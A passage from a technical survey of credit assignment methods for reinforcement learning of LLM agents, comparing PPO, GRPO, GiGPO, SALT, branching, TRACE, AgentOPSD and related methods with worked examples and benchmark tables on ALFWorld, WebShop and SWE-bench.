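Finer credit assignment does not always help. PPO's critic gives each call its own baseline, but in Du and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld, PPO reached 54.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GRPO reached 72.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 80.4% and GRPO 77.6%, a gap within the reported variation. A poor critic may add more error than it removes, as one would expect from Pernot and Retault's analysis.

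Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with rewards for individual steps. Judging from the averages they report, with a 4-billion-parameter model GRPO scored 46.3 across three sets of tasks and the best existing step-reward method scored 44.5. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the existing method scored 59.7 and GRPO scored 55.2. Their own step-reward method beat GRPO at both sizes.

### Whether length itself is the cause

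Longer tasks differ from shorter ones in many ways, so a lower score on them does not establish that credit assignment is to blame. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained models on the correct action at every step, which left no credit to assign. A model that learned four-step tasks perfectly still completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Even when given a correct history, it chose the right next action only 68.8% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50.4% in 16-step tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks gave better results, so the model could learn them, but better credit assignment alone would not have made the short-task skill transfer to longer tasks.

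*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) varied task length while rewarding only the final answer. It chained school mathematics problems so that each needed the answer to the one before. The model solved each chain in a single response, so the study covers dependent steps but not tool calls. Qwen2.5-3B solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06%, and 3.57% of five-problem chains. Handling a chain evidently takes skills beyond solving each part.

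Training only on five-problem chains left accuracy on those chains at 1.49%. Starting with single problems and lengthening the chains one problem at a time raised it to 9.82% with about the same amount of computation. Mixing all the lengths from the start gave 0%, so the order of training mattered as well as the presence of easier problems.

Motwani and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model in which a chain succeeds only if every step does. For a batch of $N$ responses and a success rate $s$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $Ns$. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, $s$ is about 35% for ten steps and 0.5% for 50. The batch needed to learn directly from long chains therefore grows exponentially with length. If the language model masters each length before moving to the next, $s$ stays high and the batch needs to grow only linearly. Real agents can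 often recover from errors, so learning directly from long chains is less difficult than the mathematical model implies.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with limits ranging from 10 to 80 turns per episode. On AppWorld, the best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, then levelled off. On BFCL, a test of multi-turn function calling, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.87% with a limit of 15 but 60.37% with a limit of 50, where training became unstable. A low limit makes some tasks impossible, so the AppWorld rise reflects having enough turns to solve more tasks as well as learning. The BFCL drop is harder to explain by the number of turns available, since the higher limit allowed every solution that the lower one did.

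### Choosing tasks and lengthening episodes gradually

The simplest way to improve the signal without changing how the trainer assigns credit is to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves. When He and colleagues filtered tasks by running each one four times, roughly 5,000 had mixed results. A task with a 50% success rate has an 87.5% chance of giving mixed results in four runs, and one with a 5% success rate has about a 19% chance. They also kept 1,000 tasks that the model failed all four times. Many of these may have been learnable, because the model would fail a task with a 5% success rate four times in a row 81% of the time.

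Such a filter goes out of date as the model improves. When Chen and colleagues sampled all tasks equally, about 60% of the successful episodes came from tasks the model already solved more than 80% of the time. Their sampler tracks the model's success rate on each task and replaces most attempts at easy tasks with attempts at harder ones that the model has solved at least once. It keeps one attempt at each easy task so that the model does not get worse at it.

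Training can also start with a low limit on episode length and raise it later. Xi and colleagues tested this with search agents. With a limit of ten turns, the agents improved faster at first than with a limit of five, but then their performance collapsed. With five turns, training was steadier but performance plateaued. Raising the limit in stages gave the best final result. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, poor credit assignment and the learning of accidental habits, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

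The schedule modestly raised the final search score, from 34% to 38.25%, and the final TextCraft score, from 89% to 91%. Ordinary training with outcome rewards had already produced most of the improvement in both cases.

A fixed schedule requires the developer to guess how long episodes should eventually be. Zhang and colleagues instead set the limit from the lengths of recent successful episodes. They take the 90th percentile, add 10 turns, and move the current limit a tenth of the way towards the result. If the limit is 50 and 90% of successes take no more than 22 turns, the target is 32 and the next limit is 48.2. The extra 10 turns allow for episodes that need more turns than the current limit to succeed, since these are cut off before they can be recorded as successes. On AppWorld, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.85% with this method, compared with 67.54% with Xi and colleagues'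 schedule and 65.78% with a constant limit of 50.

Developers have applied the same idea to longer tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) raised the limit in stages to 75 turns for research agents, and *KLong* (2026) extended the time allowed for each task. In *Long-MDR*, a run that started at 75 turns deteriorated, but it used a form of distillation, in which the model learns from another model's outputs, so it does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

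With a shorter limit, the model may learn to rush, because an episode that reaches the limit gets a reward of 0. Every attempt at a task that needs 40 calls will also fail under a limit of 15, so it makes sense to lengthen the tasks along with the limit, as Motwani and colleagues did. If the developer has a successful run and can restore its intermediate states, training can also start near the end of that run and gradually move the starting point back. Du and colleagues do this, but combine it with a different credit rule.

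### What to watch during a run

Average reward can keep rising for a while after most tasks have stopped contributing. Four other measurements help to locate the problem.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with equal outcomes, counting all-fail and all-pass separately | Either share is large or rising | Tasks are too hard or broken if all fail, too easy if all pass |
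| Entropy of the policy | A rapid fall, or a steady rise without better results | Repetitive behaviour, or updates that mostly push down the model's own responses |
| Gradient noise | Two halves of a batch give unrelated updates | Too few episodes, or too many routine calls |
| Success by task length | Gains only on short tasks | Weak signal on long tasks, or a limit that cuts them off |

*What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of equal-outcome groups from the first step. Entropy helps explain changes in this share, because a model that produces nearly the same episode every time will also tend to get the same outcome. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports this link in models that had too much supervised training beforehand, where the share peaked at 85%.

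The developer can measure gradient noise by splitting a batch into two halves and computing a gradient from each, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Episodes in the same group share a baseline, so they should stay in the same half. If the halves are independent, the average of $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is the squared length of the true average gradient, and the average of $\|g_1 - g_2\|^2/2$ is the variance of a half-batch gradient. A single pair gives a rough estimate, which averaging over several batches improves. If the squared length is tiny compared with the variance, larger batches or better-chosen tasks are likely to help more than a higher learning rate.

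Success rates by episode length are hard to interpret because failure can make an episode longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into 80 operations. Success could therefore decline steeply when plotted against the observed number of calls, even if the model handled tasks that require many calls well. A better plot sorts tasks by a length fixed before training, such as the number of steps in a reference solution, and separately marks episodes that reached the turn limit.

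## Estimating a step's credit by comparing episodes

A final reward describes a whole episode, but comparing episodes can provide evidence about individual model calls. If episodes that reach the same point mostly succeed after one response and mostly fail after another, the first response was probably better. Trainers use these differences in outcome to compute step-level advantages without a judge that scores each step. Training a critic requires only the recorded prompts and returns. Grouping methods require states that recur across episodes, and branching requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

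### A critic over calls

PPO's critic is usually a second language model that reads the prompt $p_t$ and outputs one number, $V(p_t)$, its estimate of the average return. The trainer fits the critic by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed.

If the prediction rises from one prompt to the next, the response in between probably helped. The temporal-difference error measures this rise:

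$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(p_{t+1}) - V(p_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives after call $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the value after the last call is zero.

In the median task, suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after the bug report, 0.5 once `stats.py` is in the prompt, 0.9 after the correct fix and 0.95 after the tests pass. Without discounting, the four responses in episode A get advantages of 0, +0.4, +0.05 and +0.05. In episode C, the prediction falls to 0.1 after the wrong fix and stays there when the tests pass, so the responses get 0, −0.4, 0 and −0.1. Printing the file now gets no credit or blame in either episode. The advantages still add up to +0.5 in A and −0.5 in C, so each episode's advantage has been divided among its responses.

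Predictions contain errors, so PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation, which also counts later temporal-difference errors:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a response's advantage depends only on the immediate reward and the next prediction. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V(p_t)$. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise from later calls but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

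That reliance is risky when the harness leaves relevant state out of the prompt. In the earlier example, where backing up a directory and deleting it lead to the same prompt, $\lambda = 0$ gives both commands the same advantage, while $\lambda = 1$ keeps the full difference of 0.8. If the consequences reach the prompt only after ten more calls, $\lambda = 0.9$ passes back $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of that difference. A $\lambda$ close to 1 is therefore safer when the harness omits a lot of state.

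A critic can estimate value at each token or at each turn. ArCHer (2024) combined a turn-level critic with a token-level policy-gradient update. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that a token-level critic has a harder function to learn, because most steps add one token to the context but the step after a response adds a whole block of tool output. Discounting is also difficult at the token level. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per turn leaves about 90% of the reward after ten turns, while the same factor per token leaves almost nothing after 3,000 tokens. Li and colleagues had to fix both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for the token-level critic, but 0.99 and 0.9 worked well for the turn-level one.

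On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, GRPO training collapsed with both models tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, PPO reached an average reward of 2.90 with the token-level critic and 3.74 with the turn-level one. The differences were small on WebShop, where Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.72 with GRPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.75 with turn-level PPO. These scores have no error bars, and the turn-level version also clips whole responses instead of tokens, so the critic may not explain the whole gain. The critic also needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and slight changes to either rate could make a run fail.

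*VETTA* (2026) uses one critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens. It centres the token advantages within each response and combines them with the response's own advantage, so the token advantages redistribute credit within the response without changing its average.

### Comparing calls made from the same state

GiGPO, the method of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, does without a critic. The trainer runs a group of episodes on one task as in GRPO, then looks for states that occur more than once, either in different episodes or within one. For each visit to such a state $s$, it computes the discounted return that followed, $R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, and compares it with the average over all visits:

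$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns after visits to } s)}{F}, \qquad A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t$$

$A^E$ is the episode-level advantage. The divisor $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1, and the weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the task is to buy a blue kettle from an online shop, and four episodes all reach the same page of search results. Buying a kettle takes three calls from that page: opening the product, selecting a size and paying. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $F = 1$ at both levels, the responses on the results page get these advantages:

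| Visit | Response | What followed | Discounted return | $A^S$ | $A^E + A^S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | Opens the blue kettle | Buys it | 0.90 | +0.38 | +0.88 |
| Episode 2, first visit | Opens the red kettle | Goes back to the results | 0.81 | +0.29 | +0.79 |
| Episode 2, second visit | Opens the blue kettle | Buys it | 0.90 | +0.38 | +0.88 |
| Episode 3 | Goes to the next page | Finds nothing | 0 | −0.52 | −1.02 |
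| Episode 4 | Opens the red kettle | Buys it | 0 | −0.52 | −1.02 |

Under the episode-level advantage alone, opening the red kettle gets +0.5 once and −0.5 once, which cancel. With the step-level term, it gets +0.79 and −1.02, so the update makes it slightly less likely. The step-level term also raises the advantage of opening the blue kettle.

The example also shows two general weaknesses of the method. First, the wrong click in episode 2 gets almost as much credit as the right one, because the agent recovered and discounting reduces the credit only slightly. Comparing visits to the same state removes only the influence of what happened before the visit, so later steps still affect the credit. Second, the agent returned to the results page in episode 2 because of its first click there, so the average used as the baseline for that click partly depends on the click itself. As explained earlier,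 such a baseline can bias the average update.

The method suits small text worlds because their states recur often. An ALFWorld household has a limited number of places and objects, and an inexperienced agent keeps returning to the same ones. States that occurred only once made up less than 35% of the distinct states throughout training. At iteration 10, more than a fifth of the states had ten or more visits, largely because the agent took invalid actions and went in loops. By iteration 140, most had six to eight visits in groups of eight episodes, because the agent had learned a consistent way of doing each task. Comparing episodes is then less informative, since the agent also tends to take the same action in each of them. The bookkeeping takes about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

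### Matching states with different histories

A coding agent's prompts rarely match exactly across episodes. In the median task, episodes A and C both reach a prompt that ends with the contents of `stats.py`, but the model probably worded its reasoning differently in each episode's first response. If the harness only appends to its history, every later prompt contains that earlier text, so the prompts differ for the rest of the two episodes. Exact matching on whole prompts can then match only the steps before the episodes first differ.

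GiGPO avoids this by matching the environment's current state, such as the web page, and ignoring the history. This finds more matches, but some are misleading. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent twice stands empty-handed at the same countertop. The second time, it has already found the target object and moved it. Any action it takes next is therefore more likely to end in success, and a comparison by location alone credits that action for the earlier progress.

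*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls this problem context inconsistency and finds that it can severely bias the advantages. Its method, HGPO, puts each call in several groups. Calls in the broadest group share only the current state, while those in narrower groups also share more of the recent history. Narrower groups make fairer comparisons but contain fewer calls, so HGPO takes a weighted average of the advantages from all the groups.

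Zhang and colleagues instead match calls on a summary of the state together with the subgoals already completed. Their method, MCGPO, looks for exact matches first and uses coarser ones if it cannot find evidence for both of two competing actions. It also splits each group of eight episodes into halves and judges decisions from one half using outcomes from the other, so an episode's own luck cannot determine whether its action is judged the better one. Because each half has only four episodes, the evidence for an action may still be a single episode, and the method gives such comparisons less weight.

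Recognizing completed subgoals requires rules written for each task. For WebShop, the rules use information from the program that scores purchases, including whether the product's attributes and price match the request. Many real tasks have no such program, and where one exists, using its information means training no longer relies on the final outcome alone.

### SALT's trajectory graph

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the episode-level advantages and averages them where episodes overlap. The trainer represents each episode as a path through a graph, with states as points and actions as links. It merges links that have the same starting state, action and resulting state, and gives each merged action the average of their advantages. All other actions keep the advantage of their episode.

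In the median task, if only the command counts as the action, SALT merges the step that prints `stats.py` in episodes A, B and C. Its advantages of +1, −1 and −1 are each replaced by their average, −1/3. In D, the agent prints the file after two document lookups, so the starting state is different and the call keeps its +1. The two pointless lookups also keep their +1 because they occur in no other episode. SALT therefore treats shared actions consistently but cannot distinguish a decisive action from a useless one that happened only once.

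Averaging also changes less than it appears to. If three merged calls have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, averaging gives each call −1/3 and leaves the total unchanged. If the calls had identical prompts and responses and equal weight in the loss, they would share the same gradient, so averaging would not change the update except through clipping. Averaging has an effect because the model words its reasoning differently in each call. SALT stops the trainer from rewarding one wording and punishing another because of what happened many calls later.

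SALT defines a state as the last few actions and observations. On ALFWorld, a history of one step merged too many calls, and SALT did worse than plain GRPO. Two or three steps worked best, and with five, merges became so rare that performance fell back towards GRPO's. SALT also did slightly worse than GRPO with only four episodes per task, while larger groups gave it more overlaps.

AppWorld's observations vary too much for exact matching, so Li and colleagues converted states and actions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treated two as equal if their similarity exceeded 0.8. With Qwen2.5-32B, success on the normal test tasks rose from 61.5% with GRPO to 66.2%. On the harder test tasks, it rose only from 36.3% to 36.8% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives the GRPO figure as 30.1%.

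### Mixing the two kinds of credit

GiGPO adds its two advantages in the same proportion for every call. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the proportion according to how unlikely each response was. Its method, GACA, computes the average negative log-probability per token of each response, $H_t$, and divides it by the average over the episode, $\bar H$. The result sets the weight $w_t$ of the step-level advantage:

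$$w_t = \min\left\{0.5 + 0.25\,\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\; 1\right\}, \qquad A_t = (1 - w_t)A^E + w_t A^S_t$$

A typical response gets a weight of 0.75. If the model was nearly certain of a response, the weight is close to 0.5, and if the response was twice as surprising as average, only the step-level advantage counts. The trainer already has the log-probabilities, so the extra computation takes 0.09 seconds out of about 372 per iteration.

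The reasoning is that an unlikely response suggests the model was choosing between several actions. If those actions lead to different chances of success, comparing them is more useful than looking at the episode's overall result. This reasoning fails when the model was uncertain only about wording. A test of the connection used pairs of moments from 32 episodes, with 32 new responses sampled at each moment. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the moment with the higher score and 10.4% of the time at the other, so the score gives some information about whether the model was choosing between actions.

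Controlled runs on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B separate the effects:

| Weight of the step-level advantage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode-level only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 (step-level only) | 84.6% |
| Varied by likelihood | 96.9% |
| The same weights, shuffled within each episode | 88.5% |

Combining the two advantages helps substantially, and it helps at every fixed mixture tested. It is less certain that varying the mixture helps, because the result for each setting comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run. At update 150 of 300, the adaptive run scored 92.2%. Shuffled weights also did about four points worse than a constant weight with nearly the same average, so either random weights are themselves harmful or runs with equally good methods can differ by several points.

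### Branching from a saved state

The trainer can save a state and run several continuations from it, rather than wait for episodes to reach the same state by chance. This directly estimates the chance of success from that point but requires more calls.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du et al.) splits each episode into a beginning and an ending. The model generates several beginnings, and the trainer groups those that reach the same endpoint, then samples several endings from each endpoint. A beginning gets credit based on the success rate of the endings that follow it, and an ending gets credit based on how it compares with the other endings from the same endpoint.

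Suppose two beginnings reach different endpoints, and four endings are run from each. Three endings succeed from the first endpoint and one from the second. The average success rate is 0.5, so the first beginning gets +0.25 and the second gets −0.25. Each ending is compared with the average of the other three from the same endpoint, so at the first endpoint each success gets +1/3 and the failure gets −1. A good beginning thus keeps its credit even when the ending that followed it failed. The method also needs a successful reference run for each task, for the backward-moving starting points described earlier.

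In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply branching to coding. From each episode they choose up to four calls at which the model was uncertain, preferring file edits and shell commands. They restore the state before each call, make the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is its episode's reward minus the branch's reward. All other calls keep the episode-level advantage.

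A single branch gives a noisy comparison. If the original action succeeds 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, the difference is +1 in 36% of cases, −1 in 16% and zero otherwise. The average is the correct +0.2, but estimating it reliably takes many branches. The alternative must also differ from the original action, so the method optimizes a somewhat different objective than the ordinary policy gradient does.

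With Qwen3-14B and three training seeds, branching raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 36.4% with GRPO to 41.7%. On SWE-bench Live, which has newer issues, the rate rose from 31.1% to 35.9%. Branching also increased computation by 71%, from 188 to 321 hours on H100 processors. With the same training time as branching on the same machine, GRPO ran 37,824 episodes instead of 24,000, but its success rate on Verified rose only to 36.7%, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

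The advantage of branching depends on restoring states with little overhead. In a smaller single-seed test, branching scored 36.2% against GRPO's 33.4%. When Li and colleagues counted the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying at twice its actual amount, branching scored 34.8%, and at four times it scored 33.2%, slightly below GRPO. They also used only tasks that behaved consistently over three repeated runs, because a difference between two branches means little if the environment behaves differently each time.

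The call-level boundary lets the trainer ignore the harness's state $h_t$ and the state of the outside world $e_t$ when it assigns episode-level credit, but to branch, the trainer must restore both. A snapshot of the repository covers only some of $e_t$, and a harness may also hold a message list, notes, a running subagent or a count of remaining calls. If the harness cannot save these, the proxy could in principle rebuild them by restarting the episode and returning the recorded responses up to the branching point. That works only if the tools give the same results as before, and it would repeat any side effects, such as sending an email.

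### What the scores depend on

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests on ALFWorld and WebShop with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the baseline and then for the method.

| Method | Baseline | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, with $F = 1$ | GRPO | 72.8 → 86.1 | 77.6 → 90.2 | 56.8 → 67.4 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
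| SALT | GRPO | 81.8 → 85.2 | 72.5 → 77.8 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 76.2 |
| SALT | RLOO, which uses a leave-one-out baseline | 79.2 → 84.0 | 79.3 → 87.3 | 71.6 → 75.8 | 76.8 → 75.2 |
| MCGPO | GraphGPO | 92.6 → 93.7 | 94.8 → 96.3 | 77.0 → 78.1 | 80.7 → 81.2 |
| GACA | GRPO, published scores | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 |
| Du and colleagues' branching | GRPO, published scores | 72.8 → 90.1 | 77.6 → 96.1 | 56.8 → 80.2 | 66.1 → 82.6 |

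GraphGPO, the baseline for MCGPO, merges the episodes of a group into one graph and credits an action for bringing the agent closer to a successful state.

Baseline scores vary between papers almost as much as scores vary between methods. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO scored 72.8% in the GiGPO experiments and 81.8% in SALT's. GACA's episode-level control, which is close to GRPO, reached 85.9%, so more than half of GACA's 24-point lead over the published GRPO score of 72.8% comes from differences in training and evaluation. PPO varied even more, from 54.4% in the GiGPO experiments to 83.5% in SALT's, so the poor PPO result mentioned earlier is weak evidence about critics in general. Comparisons deserve more weight when one group ran both methods with the same code, as for GiGPO, SALT and MCGPO.

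Scores on ALFWorld are also approaching the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement. MCGPO's tests use 128 validation tasks, so one percentage point is just over one task. Its gains on ALFWorld with these models are within or close to the variation between seeds. It did better on WebShop with the newer Qwen3 models, gaining 4.0 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter model.

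Coding is a harder test of state matching. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with several methods on 1,952 repair tasks, adapting GiGPO and GraphGPO to repositories. It measured average success over four attempts on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer repair tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
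| Before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |

GiGPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from about 13 points on ALFWorld to less than one on SWE-bench Verified. Cui and colleagues attribute this to how detailed repository states are, since even a compressed description can match more states only by keeping less information about progress. An outcome-only version of their method, with a leave-one-out baseline and a penalty for badly formatted responses, scored 59.4%, a point above GiGPO. The full method reached 63.8%, but it uses information from hidden tests during the episode. GiGPO shortened episodes by 20 turns, perhaps because discounting favours actions that lead to success sooner.

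Branching creates comparisons where none occur naturally. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 5.3 points over GRPO, a larger gain than GiGPO's 0.2 or GraphGPO's 1.7. The experiments used different models and training tasks, so the scores themselves are not comparable. None of these experiments ran on live websites. Live pages change between visits, which makes matches unreliable, and an agent cannot undo a purchase or unsend a message to try another branch. A critic does not need matches or restored states, but the turn-level results come from a simulated shop and a box-pushing puzzle.

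## Scoring steps with judges, reference answers or teachers

If all eight attempts at a task fail, neither GRPO nor GiGPO can distinguish good calls from bad ones. Other trainers use information beyond the final reward, such as the correct answer, a judge's opinion or a hint that the policy did not see. They turn it into a score for each call, then either add the score to the episode-level advantage or multiply the advantage by it. When all outcomes are equal, the episode-level advantage is zero, so only an added score has an effect.

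### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE (Tao et al., July 2026) trains search agents on questions with short correct answers, which are hidden from the policy. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability that it would write the correct answer next, given the transcript so far. A call earns credit if its result raised that probability.

Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap and the credit for call $k$ are

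$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

Halving the gap gives a credit of $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large the gap was. Tao and colleagues prefer this to the raw change in log-probability because reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half the remaining uncertainty, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 removes almost none. The credits in an episode add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so useless calls cannot increase the total.

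A search may return only links, and the answer becomes predictable once the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each tool call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. The last three tool calls also get an extra share of the outcome advantage. TRACE multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the episode-level advantage.

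Suppose an agent searches, opens a page that contains the answer, and then runs a redundant search. The gap starts at 4.

| Call | Gap afterwards | $\delta$ | Averaged credit | Advantage if every attempt fails | Advantage if this attempt fails with $A^E = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.09 | −1.11 |
| Open the page | 1 | 1.39 | 0.77 | +0.15 | −1.10 |
| Search again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.32 |

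When every attempt fails, TRACE encourages the two useful calls. When some other attempts succeed, it discourages all three calls in this failed attempt, the redundant search most strongly.

Tao and colleagues trained an agent on synthetic questions that require finding several documents in sequence. The agent could search a fixed document collection, open documents and look for text in them, using up to 60 tool calls. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs hard research questions with a fixed document collection, and on three benchmarks that use the live web.

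| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B model | Average of all four, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B model | Average of all four, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

All the trained versions of a model used the same data, tools and final reward, so the comparison of training methods is fair. The smaller model gained 28.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 22.8 from outcome rewards alone and another 5.6 from adding TRACE.

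Single runs with the 4B model suggest that the score depends on how the step credit is calculated and weighted. Using the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4, compared with 35.5 for the log-ratio. Putting too much weight on the step credit lowered the score to 31.1, and the longest look-ahead window lowered it to 28.9, below GRPO. Replacing the frozen starting model with a checkpoint from step 200 made little difference.

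TRACE suits short answers. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to coding, where the output may be a patch to several files. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one reference patch may be a poor measure of progress. The transcript can also distort the score. A query that contains a lucky guess could raise the answer's probability before the agent has found any evidence. If the trainer uses recorded prompts as the transcript and the harness has dropped a useful passage from the next prompt, the model's last call will get a lower score because of the harness's omission.

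### Tool status, rules and judges

Many tasks have no reference answer, but tools usually report whether they worked. In Agent Lightning, Luo and colleagues use automatic intermediate rewarding to turn monitoring signals, such as a tool's return status, into rewards for individual calls. Developers can customize the conversion. These rewards take very little compute, but they can credit a command that runs without errors and doesn't help with the task.

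*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific rules. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no tests for each benchmark, including five to detect useful new information, five for invalid actions and five for completed operations. Ordinary code fills in the details of each task, such as which object to find, and applies the tests to every action and its result, so no language model acts as a judge during training.

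The tests produce two rewards. The first adds points for useful information and completed operations, subtracts points for invalid actions, and can reward the same observation more than once. The second rewards a condition only the first time an episode meets it. TRCA weights the first at 20% and the second at 80%, then adds their sum to the environment's reward. It then computes a step-level advantage by comparing discounted returns between calls made in similar states, as GiGPO does, and adds it to the episode-level advantage.

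ProCAP, by Zhong and colleagues, uses a frozen judge model with 27 billion parameters. The judge reads the task, up to five earlier turns, and the current turn with its result. It labels whether the turn followed the task's requirements, used known information properly, and made progress. Fixed rules then convert the labels to a numerical credit. In the earlier playlist example, deleting the song from one playlist adds 0.5 for progress, and losing track of the other playlist subtracts 0.6, for a total of −0.1. An execution error caps the credit at −0.1, and breaking a core requirement sets it to −0.9 whatever else the turn achieved. ProCAP subtracts a group average from these credits and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

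### Scores that multiply the outcome

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, give the extra information to a second copy of the policy, which acts as a teacher. The model scores each of its own responses twice, once under the original prompt and once with added advice about useful subgoals and actions. The advice comes from an existing library and is available only in training. The evidence from call $k$ is

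$$e_k = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid p_k, \text{advice})}{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid p_k)}$$

A positive value means that the advice makes the response more likely, which the method treats as a sign that the response helped.

AgentOPSD then keeps a running estimate of the chance of success. It starts from the group's success rate, adds each new piece of evidence on the log-odds scale, and reduces the weight of older evidence by 5% per turn. A call's credit is the change it makes to this estimate. Evidence of 1 raises the estimate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, so the same evidence earns more credit when the outcome is uncertain. In failed episodes, the method reverses the sign of the credit. It then standardizes the credits within each episode and converts them to positive multipliers for the episode's advantage.

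With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, AgentOPSD reached 89.1% success, compared with 81.2% for GRPO and 88.4% for StepOPSD, which scores each step separately using the same advice. On WebShop, AgentOPSD scored 79.7%, below the 82.8% of another method that used the same advice. These results are stronger evidence for using the advice than for AgentOPSD's way of using it.

In a later, shorter paper also called *AgentOPSD*, Li (2026) removed parts of the method one at a time. Using $e_k$ directly instead of the running estimate lowered the ALFWorld score from 89.1% to 82.8%. But letting evidence fade by 10% per turn instead of 5% lowered it to 82.0%, while no fading gave 87.5%. The 6.3-point drop may be partly chance if a small change in fading can move the score by seven points. Li's derivation also uses the ordinary policy to approximate the policy's behaviour in failed episodes. This assumes that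 success is rare, so the approximation gets worse as the agent improves.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside information. The policy cites the earlier turns that mattered most, both when it summarizes a full context and at the end of the episode. The trainer compares these citations across the group. In a successful episode, it multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a number above 1, and by a larger number if at least two successful episodes and no failed ones cited a similar turn. If a failed episode also cited a similar turn, the turn gets no extra credit. In a failed episode, a cited turn can get a larger penalty if at least two failed episodes and no successful ones cited a similar turn.

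On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% when trained with Self-Credit and 27.7% with GRPO. It scored 32.1% with SUPO, which trains with summaries but no step-level credit. These scores are averages over three training seeds, but the test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 8.5-point lead over SUPO amounts to about seven questions.

| Method | Source of the step score | Effect on the episode-level advantage | Extra model computation in training |
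|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | The correct answer | Adds to it | A frozen model scores the answer after each tool call |
| TRCA | Rules written in advance | Adds to it | None |
| ProCAP | A judge model and error patterns | Adds to it | One judge call per turn |
| AgentOPSD | Advice hidden from the acting policy | Multiplies it | A second scoring of each response |
| Self-Credit | The policy's own citations | Multiplies it | Writing the citations |

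### How a step score can change the goal

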